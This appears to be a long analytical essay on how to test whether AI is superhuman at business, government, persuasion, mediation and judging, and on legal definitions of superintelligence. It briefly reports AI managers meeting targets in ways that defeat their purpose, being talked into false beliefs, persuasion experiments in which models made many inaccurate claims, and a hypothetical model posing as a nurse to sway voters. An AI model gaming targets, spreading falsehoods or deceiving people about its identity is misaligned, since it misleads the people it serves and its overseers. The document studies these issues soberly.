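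Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids it. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A human shopkeeper might not know about the onion law but would probably know about the minimum wage.

Newer trials have gone no better. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which helped run Anthropic's shop, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. The agent, Mona, arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). In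 November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and running the AI often cost as much as the day's revenue or more, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

Luna, another AI manager, runs a shop in San Francisco. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which many human managers would also have done. But Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder before the dismissal, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

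On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published a test of three of the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. All 15 businesses lost money, so a manager who left the money in the bank would have done better than any of the models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

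Most human founders would also make a loss in their first 77 hours, so that test is weak evidence of who is better at business. The café and the shop have run for longer, but nobody opened matching ones with human managers, and plenty of human-run cafés fail too. The kind of mistake AI managers make is better evidence, because a competent café manager does not forget last week's order and place it again. Until AI managers stop making such errors, we can be fairly sure that they are not better than every person at running a business. Once they stop, examiners will need proper comparisons, perhaps with 20 cafés and a coin toss to decide which ones get a human manager.

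An AI manager's results would depend partly on how people treat it. Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick Claudius, and once persuaded it that an employee named Mihir had won an election to be chief executive. They would probably have tried this less with a human colleague. If a café's workers ignored sensible instructions because they came from a machine, the café would do badly even though the decisions were good. An examiner judging how clever the system is should discount that failure, but an owner who wants a successful café should count it.

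### Four ways to test a government

Nobody can set up 20 matching countries, so examiners would need another way to find out whether a system governs well. They have four main options, each of which could test how well it sets the minimum wage.

They could *replay past decisions*. The system would receive everything a government knew in 1997, for example, and choose a wage. This is cheap and harmless, but, as in the Einstein test, the system may have read what happened next. Allen and McDonald had a similar problem with their battery game. When given the game's name, four of the six models they checked could describe it and how to win it, though none recognised it after the researchers renamed the company and its products. Britain in 1997 would be much harder to disguise. And if the system chose a different wage from the government's, nobody could look up how many people would have lost their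 jobs at that wage.

A *simulation* does show what follows from each choice, but only under its author's assumptions. Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage destroys, so whether a simulation rewards high or low wages depends on how readily its author assumes employers cut staff. The battery game has the same weakness. Its author decided that the new technology could take off, so the cautious newer models lost to o3-mini. They might have done better than o3-mini in a version where the technology never worked.

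The system could instead make non-binding decisions in parallel with the real government, which would publish them in advance and then ignore them. The system couldn't have read about the outcomes, because they wouldn't have happened yet. But suppose the government raises the minimum wage when the system would have left it unchanged, and unemployment then rises slightly. That wouldn't show the system was right, because unemployment might have risen anyway. The system also never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices. After each disagreement it starts again from the situation the government created, so a bad long-term plan could look sensible for years.

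*Randomised policy trials* come closest to showing what a policy does. A government would choose districts at random, apply the system's wage in half of them and the officials' wage in the rest, and compare the results. Governments have run such trials for single programmes. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced cash payments to poor families in 506 villages in a random order, so that researchers could compare villages already receiving the money with those still waiting.

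Many of a president's most important decisions can't be divided this way. A country can't go to war in half of its districts, or have two interest rates with one currency. Effects also spread between districts, since a restaurant might move a mile down the road to pay the lower wage. And a legislature that lets a system set wages in 50 districts gives it some power before the trial has shown whether the system deserves it.

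The most practical approach would combine these methods. A system could make decisions in parallel with officials for several years, and a government could then run small trials of the policies on which they disagreed most. This would test individual policies quite well, but it would leave out emergencies, which are rare and very different from each other, and in which a president's judgment may matter most.

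### How many countries would it take?

Even a perfect randomised trial of whole governments would need an enormous amount of data. Suppose examiners want to know whether a system raises annual economic growth by half a percentage point. That sounds small, but after 30 years it would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth also goes up and down for reasons unrelated to the government, with a standard deviation of, say, two points. The standard formula gives the number of years of government needed in each group:

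n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, 2, and δ is the gain the examiners hope to detect, 0.5. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where there is none at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The trial would need about 251 country-years under the system and another 251 under people, each more than the 237 years the United States has had presidents.

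Fifty countries could provide about that much data in ten years, with 25 in each group. But the formula assumes that country-years are independent, when a country's good years tend to come together and one financial crisis can hit dozens of countries at once. If the correlation between any two years in the same country were 0.2, ten years of data from each country would require 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many country-years. Each group would then need about 703 country-years, or about 70 countries. The two groups together would need about 140 countries, out of fewer than 200 in the world, and this calculation still ignores crises that cross borders.

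A larger effect would be much easier to detect, because the number of country-years needed falls with the square of the gain. If the system added two points of growth a year, 16 independent country-years in each group would be enough. But there may be a limit to how much any government can add to growth, since it can't prevent a drought or a recession abroad. If half a point is the most that good government can add in a rich country, a superintelligence would be as hard to detect there as a very capable human president.

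Companies are easier to study because there are many more of them. Suppose shareholders' annual returns vary by 30 percentage points and a better chief executive would add five. The same formula gives about 565 company-years in each group, which 57 companies per group could supply in ten years. Their boards would have to agree to have their chief executives chosen at random.

### Better by whose standards?

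Few people would judge a government by economic growth alone, even though growth is easy to measure. Suppose a system adds half a percentage point to annual growth, mainly by moving public investment from declining towns to large cities. A young engineer in the capital might call it the best government the country has ever had, while a retired miner whose local hospital has closed might call it the worst. They could agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether the system governs better than any person.

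Examiners could combine growth, health, poverty, crime and other measures into one score, but they would have to decide how much each counts. The adventurous and cautious battery companies swapped places when the weights changed, and the ranking of governments would change too. Parties fight elections largely over what matters most, so an examiner who chose the weights would be taking a side. Even instrumentalists, who think only results can justify a way of ruling, have to choose which results count.

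A test could avoid weighting different measures by requiring the system to do at least as well as people on every one. A system that made a country richer, healthier, safer and more equal would impress supporters of most parties. But most policies make something worse, and a system that greatly reduced poverty could fail because train journeys became slightly slower. Somebody would also have to decide which measures to include, and civil liberties and the interests of people not yet born are easy to leave out because they are hard to measure.

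Examiners could let voters decide whether the system had governed well. Voters know what they care about, but they often credit governments for booms that would have happened anyway. They might also approve of a system because it was good at making excuses.

Alternatively, elected politicians could set the goals and examiners could check how well the system meets them. This would work best for narrow goals, such as shorter hospital queues. But a system can meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose, as Seymour Cash did when it cut discounts and tripled refunds. Choosing between goals is also a large part of a president's job, so a system that only pursued other people's goals could prove itself an exceptional civil servant without being tested on whether it could do better than a president.

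"A better job" has a much clearer meaning for a chief executive than for a president, because a company's owners usually agree that they want it to make money, even if its workers and neighbours want other things. A laboratory falls in between, because scientists might agree on which discoveries are real but still argue over whether a cure for malaria is worth more than a theory of dark matter.

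## Would persuading, mediating and judging better than people show it?

Presidents and chief executives spend much of their time persuading people, settling quarrels and making rulings that others have to live with. Unlike the validity of a proof, success at this work depends on how the audience reacts, so a speech that changes nobody's mind has failed as persuasion.

Skill and manipulation can earn the same score on a test that counts only how many people were persuaded. Suppose two campaigners each win over 100 voters, one by explaining a tax plan clearly and the other by inventing a scandal about the opposing candidate. Both campaigners would get the same score on this test.

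### Passing as human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange text messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators had five minutes to talk to the person and the machine at once, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

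Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, in character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
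| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 in character seemed more human than the real people did. But most interrogators made small talk, and only about 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. To pass the test, a superintelligence would have to hide most of its ability. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

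A later version in Finland had a similar result, although its researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that, by the end, judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is too few games to rule out a small advantage for the judges, such as being right 60% of the time in the long run.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes running the test in both directions. System A is more intelligent than system B if A can pass as B but B can't pass as A. A superintelligence could then show it was ahead, because it could imitate a person and no person could imitate it. But the bar seems far too low. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, has already passed as a person in short chats, and no person could pass as GPT-4.5 if the examiner asked for the same paragraph in 30 languages. GPT-4.5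 would probably already rank above people, and the ranking wouldn't show by how much.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a more promising test because a system can do better than people without pretending to be human. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another participant or GPT-4. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) explains that participants weren't told whether their opponent was a person or GPT-4. Some debaters received personal details about their opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation.

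With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% compared with human debaters. If someone had an even chance of reaching a certain level of agreement after debating a person, the chance after debating GPT-4 would be about 65%. Without the details, the odds rose by only 21.3%, which could easily be due to chance. The human debaters were other participants, so beating them is a much smaller achievement than beating the best barrister or party leader.

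*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after an earlier experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

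Personal details, which had mattered so much in the debates with GPT-4, added less than half a point on average. Facts and evidence made a much bigger difference. Models told to concentrate on them were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of the claims were wrong. When the March 2025 GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most effective techniques would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so few people would have time to check them.

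When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying may not be why the models won. Their errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Still, measuring persuasion by changed opinions counts a listener who believed something false as a full success.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. Their experiments compared the models with no persuasion, so they can't show whether AI is already more persuasive than those people. They also paid participants, which gave them a reason to stay in the conversation that a voter at home wouldn't have.

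Examiners could partly separate skill from manipulation by having each system argue for some true claims and some false ones. Suppose one system moves people 20 points towards true claims and 4 points towards false ones, while another moves them 12 points towards either. Both average 12 points, but only the first is much more persuasive when its claim is true. This test works for questions with known answers, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, but not for questions like how high taxes should be.

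### Helping opponents agree

A mediator has to satisfy people who want different things. Tessler and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Members of a group each write down their opinion on a social or political issue. The system drafts a statement that they might all endorse, then revises it in response to their criticism.

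The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased, according to the study's abstract. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions.

The developers trained the Habermas Machine to maximise the group's approval, but a mediator can win approval by avoiding the problem. If villagers disagree about a bypass, they might all endorse a statement that any new road should respect both residents and the environment, but still not know whether to build it. The Habermas Machine seems to have done better, because its statements prominently included dissenting views and people's views moved closer together.

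But the participants had little to lose by agreeing. A union and an employer may both praise a mediator's summary and still refuse to sign a pay deal. Members of a group may also need to deal with each other directly if they are to cooperate later. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A stronger test would give real disputes to the system and to professional mediators, then check a year later which agreements had held.

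### A writing contest for judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that we should in principle accept an AI system as a judge if it is secure against hacking and regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions. An opinion is a judge's written explanation of a decision. A panel of people would compare the opinions, in what Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes as a legal version of the Turing test. The panel should not know who wrote which opinion, because its members' feelings about machines could affect their marks.

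Volokh makes persuasiveness the standard instead of correctness. This helps because experts often disagree about the correct answer to a hard case but can still say which opinion argues better. However, an opinion might persuade by leaving out an awkward precedent. Legal experts are harder to fool than the general public, but to notice this they would need the full case file and enough time to read it.

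An experiment with law professors came fairly close to Volokh's contest. Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had 16 American professors write and answer 40 questions typical of a contract law course. The professors then compared human and AI answers without knowing which was which. The AI answers won about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They were also flagged as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than the human ones, according to Stanford University (2026). Style, length and clarity explained little of the preference, ThePrint reports.

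Even so, the models did only about as well as the best of the professors. Explaining contract law to a student is also much easier than deciding a case where both sides have good lawyers.

### GPT and the federal judges

A judge's opinion doesn't always reveal the reasons for a decision, but an experiment can help identify them. In *Judge AI*, first circulated in 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A military leader was appealing against his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In some versions he regretted the violence, and in others he ridiculed the court. The versions also differed in whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or overturning the conviction.

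GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges favoured the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. None of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a panel reading their opinions would not have known that it mattered. GPT-4o never gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict to the one it chose, but three judges did, perhaps because they had only an hour.

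*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) followed this with a more ordinary case. A passenger is seriously injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

In half the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming and must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, the judge sits in South Dakota and must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's original designers took this to mean the state where both people lived.

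GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time. The versions of the case had different numbers of judges. If each version counts equally, judges gave that answer about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. Sympathy for either party had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Running GPT-5 200 times is more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges, so the perfect score shows consistency on this case, not that GPT-5 would do as well on others.

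### Should a judge always follow the rule?

South Dakota's wording leaves judges some discretion, and Posner and Saran doubt that judges who chose the place of the accident were necessarily wrong, so the gap between GPT-5 and the judges may be smaller than it looks. The judges also seemed to dislike the limit on damages, applying it 31% of the time when the designers' answers would have required it 46% of the time.

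If the judges were avoiding the limit on purpose, there is a good argument against them. Elected legislators are entitled to set such a limit, and a judge who avoids it by misapplying a different rule overrules them without admitting it. Two people with identical injuries could receive $250,000 or $750,000 depending on the judge, whereas GPT-5 would treat them alike.

The counterargument is that legislators can't foresee every case, and some rules are unjust. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment. Judges who avoided the limit may have recognised a problem that the law had not yet corrected. But the court ruled openly that the limit violated the right to a jury trial, and its decision applied to everyone, whereas quiet evasion helps only claimants who get a sympathetic judge.

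Posner has another reason to doubt that GPT is the better judge. Law students had also taken the war crimes test, and they followed the precedent much as GPT-4o did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. His argument is that if students aren't better judges than professionals, a model that decides like them isn't either. But the test covered only one kind of case, so this doesn't follow. Students might apply precedents more faithfully than judges and still be much worse at running a trial or deciding whether a witness is lying.

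Experiments on a wider range of cases give a better reason for doubt. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rules against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be better at weighing the two.

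Consistency is also less reassuring when the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each model was very consistent, but a court that adopted one would also be choosing the view of contracts reflected in its advice.

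A judge who was better than any person would presumably follow the rules in most cases, recognise the rare case where a rule caused an unintended injustice, and openly explain any departure from the rules. A test that measures only rule-following gives full marks to a system that never makes an exception. Measuring agreement with human judges rewards a system for copying their mistakes.

### When people know it is a machine

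Turing's test, the debates with GPT-4 and the law professors' comparisons all hid which side was the machine. Examiners need to hide this to measure ability without also measuring prejudice. In real work, though, people usually know or find out whether they are dealing with a machine, and knowing can change the result.

Suppose experts prefer an AI system's opinions to a judge's 70% of the time when they don't know who wrote them, but only 45% when they do. The opinions are the same in both cases, so the 25-point drop reflects what the experts think of machines. The first figure is the better measure of legal skill, but the second matters more to a court that plans to publish the opinions under the system's name.

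Disclosure can also reveal that a system's success depended on deception. GPT-4.5 did best in the Turing test when it pretended to be a teenager. A model might similarly persuade voters by claiming to be a nurse who has seen the effects of hospital cuts. If the model lost its advantage once voters knew it was a machine, they might be prejudiced against machines, or they might have trusted it because of experience it never had.

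A judge's identity matters even if every opinion is excellent. In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) imagine the public discovering that the US Chief Justice is a machine. His past opinions would be the same and would do just as well in Volokh's contest, but people would immediately want to know whether his appointment was valid and his decisions still counted.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises a different objection to evaluating a system by its output. Even if the system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, it would do so from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. This matters to anyone who thinks a judge must decide for legal reasons, though perhaps not to someone who cares only about getting the right verdict.

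A blind contest therefore tests the task of writing opinions but not the role of judge. The retired law professor who spotted the sentencing mistake could win every such contest and still have no power to sentence anyone. Telling the panel who wrote each opinion wouldn't change this, and neither would a survey showing that people thought an AI judge was fair.

If a system out-argued the best advocates, settled disputes that professional mediators could not, and wrote better opinions than any judge, it would have an extraordinary command of language and understanding of how people react. That would be good evidence of superintelligence in some of the domains where machines are hardest to test. It would not show that the system was honest, or that it could do unrelated work such as designing a bridge.

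Superhuman persuasion would also make other evidence less reliable, including voters' judgments of how well a system had governed. The more persuasive a system is, the more examiners should rely on results that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as computer-checked proofs and forecasts that come true.

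## How have laws, contracts and treaties defined superintelligence, and who would decide?

Legislators and lawyers have had to define superintelligence and AGI before researchers have agreed on a test for either. A law meant to prevent superintelligence needs a definition that regulators can apply before a superintelligent system exists. Someone also needs the authority to decide whether a system meets the definition, and the people who know most about the system often have a stake in the decision.

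### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until safety rules are in place, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. British legislators have a bill with a similar aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

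The American bill's sponsors have described the banned systems inconsistently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the ban covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office on the same day, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reported that a system would have to exceed human ability to be banned.

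The summary's wording would ban a system exactly as good as people, but the other two wordings would not. None of the three requires the system to be far better than people, as Bostrom's definition does, and the summary's version actually defines AGI. They also don't specify which people to compare the system with. Today's best models might already qualify if compared with an average adult, but not if compared with the best expert in every field.

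Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he argues that a permanent ban by one country goes too far, though he can see a case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years.

A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, because it concerns dangerous abilities rather than average performance. But nobody can safely test it directly. Examiners could check whether a system can hack a network or persuade people, but they would then have to argue about whether those abilities are enough for a successful coup.

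### Precursor traits

To catch dangerous systems earlier, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

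A ban on precursors is easier to enforce in time because a regulator can look for them in models that already exist. Counting the ability to do AI research as a precursor also makes sense if Good was right about an intelligence explosion, since a machine with that ability might soon help to build a superintelligence. However, the regulator can test a model only after it has been trained, so it could stop the next system but could not prevent the creation of the first one to show the trait.

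Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, so by their own account these models have at least two of the banned traits. The magazine accepts that people could argue about whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, where METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it sees no room for argument about "automate".

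If a model writes the code while people choose the experiments, a defence lawyer would have a little room to argue that the bill covers only models that automate the whole process. In response, the prosecutor could read the sponsors' press release to the jury. The penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer who knew the model might have the trait and went ahead anyway could be convicted. Because the ban covers possession, it might even apply to a university that had downloaded a capable open model.

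Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered this objection publicly, but their earlier statements suggest they might accept much of it. Casar said in September that AI models had already become too powerful to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. If he is right, the law should cover today's best models. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it.

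In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. It might exclude models that the current bill covers only because they can hack. But the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the narrower bill would need much more careful wording.

### Counting chips

Drafters can avoid testing models by limiting the computing power that goes into them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development stops, has drafted an international agreement that does this.

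*Article II* of the draft agreement defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond people that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector could not apply this definition, which the draft calls operational, because the only conclusive test would be the destruction of humanity. The agreement therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks its limits is trying to create superintelligence. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone carrying more than a certain amount of a drug intends to sell it, so prosecutors do not have to prove intent.

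The limits are expressed in *floating-point operations*, or FLOP, the individual sums a computer does while training a model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ of them. It also defines a "covered" cluster as any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, each of which can do 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running perfectly would take about two years to reach the limit:

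10²⁴ / (16 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

A regulator could apply these limits before a system is built. When developers plan a training run, they know roughly how much computing it will use, but they find out what the model can do only afterwards. Inspectors can also count chips without understanding how the model works. The draft lets countries use satellites and other remote sensors to look for hidden clusters, much as they look for missile sites.

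Computing power is a poor guide to ability, though. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 20 times the limit to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and was not superintelligent. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount required fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes ten times the limit today would fit under it in just over two years. A fixed limit would therefore stop many harmless models now and might miss a dangerous one later. MIRI's draft allows the limits to change, but this helps only if the people in charge notice that a limit has become too loose.

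### Is it worth banning harmless systems?

Precursor traits and computing limits both catch systems that would never have become superintelligent. Whether this is acceptable depends on how likely a banned project was to end in disaster and on how much people lose when the project was harmless. Assuming that the ban works, it does more good than harm if:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the project would have led to a catastrophe, L is the loss from that catastrophe, and B is the benefit of a harmless project. If p is 1%, the loss has to be more than 99 times the benefit.

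People who think superintelligence could kill everyone believe the loss would be so large that even a tiny probability of it justifies a ban. MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think racing towards superintelligence would be worse. Opponents of the bill emphasise the burden a ban would impose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement by its president, Daniel Castro. ITIF (2026) expects more capable systems to speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and reduce costs for families.

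More careful wording would help both sides, because the ban could give the same protection while blocking fewer harmless projects. But two people who agreed on the definition could still disagree about the ban if one put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other put it at one in a billion.

### Agreements with no threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is a petition to ban superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to Bostrom's and has the same gaps. The petition's main addition is two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) quotes both conditions.

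Legislators who copied the petition's conditions into law would have to define how many scientists make a consensus and how much public support counts as strong. The scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one to study. The draft bill proposes a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which are much easier to identify than superintelligence.

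The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids the problem of definition by using "super intelligence" as President Trump's new name for AI. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies building the most advanced models should have four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

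1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

Companies can start these checks as soon as training begins, because nobody has to decide whether the model is superintelligent. For the same reason, a company can't use the checks to decide when to stop. A superintelligent system could pass all four if the company monitored it properly. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

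On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and raise those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

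The two men don't give a number for the first limit, or say who would check that companies respect it or what the penalty would be for a company that doesn't. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people. Omitting these details may be reasonable in an initial proposal, since competitors would distrust a number that OpenAI had picked. But until somebody supplies them, a company can support the proposal without changing anything it does.

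Perplexity, the proposed yardstick, can't show how far a model is ahead of people. Raising the limit on AI as human abilities grow could also defeat the limit's purpose. If people become more capable mainly because AI helps them, every improvement in AI would raise the limit.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to settle a similar question by contract. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The board could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that it was AGI, which gave OpenAI an incentive to make that declaration and Microsoft an incentive to dispute it.

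In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than the ability to do "most economically valuable work", but it also depends on prices, competitors and marketing. A popular entertainment app might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs, and a company might lose money on a far more capable system.

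A new agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2025 required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and some of its rights to OpenAI's research, depended on the panel's verdict. This protected Microsoft from a false declaration. The same arrangement would not work for a ban on superintelligence, because the panel could act only after a company made a declaration, and a company that faces prosecution for building superintelligence will not declare it.

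In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. They could replace the definition with a date because they only needed to know when the payments would end, but legislators who want to prevent superintelligence still need a definition.

### Who should decide?

Five kinds of judge could rule on whether a system is superintelligent. The table compares how much each would know, how independent each would be, and which verdict each would have reason to favour.

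| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, because it built the system | None | Yes if the verdict brings money or fame, no if it brings a ban |
| Expert panel | Good, if the developer gives it full access | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Members may want to please whoever appoints them |
| Regulator | Depends on its power to inspect | Independent of companies if well funded, but not of the government | Yes to avoid blame for a disaster, no if the government wants growth |
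| Court | Little, so it relies on witnesses | High | Little stake, but the burden of proof can favour either side |
| International body | Depends on what countries let it see | Independent of any one country, but not of its members together | Members want yes for rivals and no for themselves |

A developer that advertises superintelligence to its customers would probably tell a court that the word was only marketing. Its knowledge is still essential, so a law should require it to hand over its evidence but not let it decide what the evidence means.

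Regulators could decide instead, but the US government currently relies heavily on companies' cooperation. In August 2026 the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, which the White House would not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained about "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a regulator is too lenient if they can't see the standard it applies. Senator Josh Hawley's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a more formal arrangement by requiring the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

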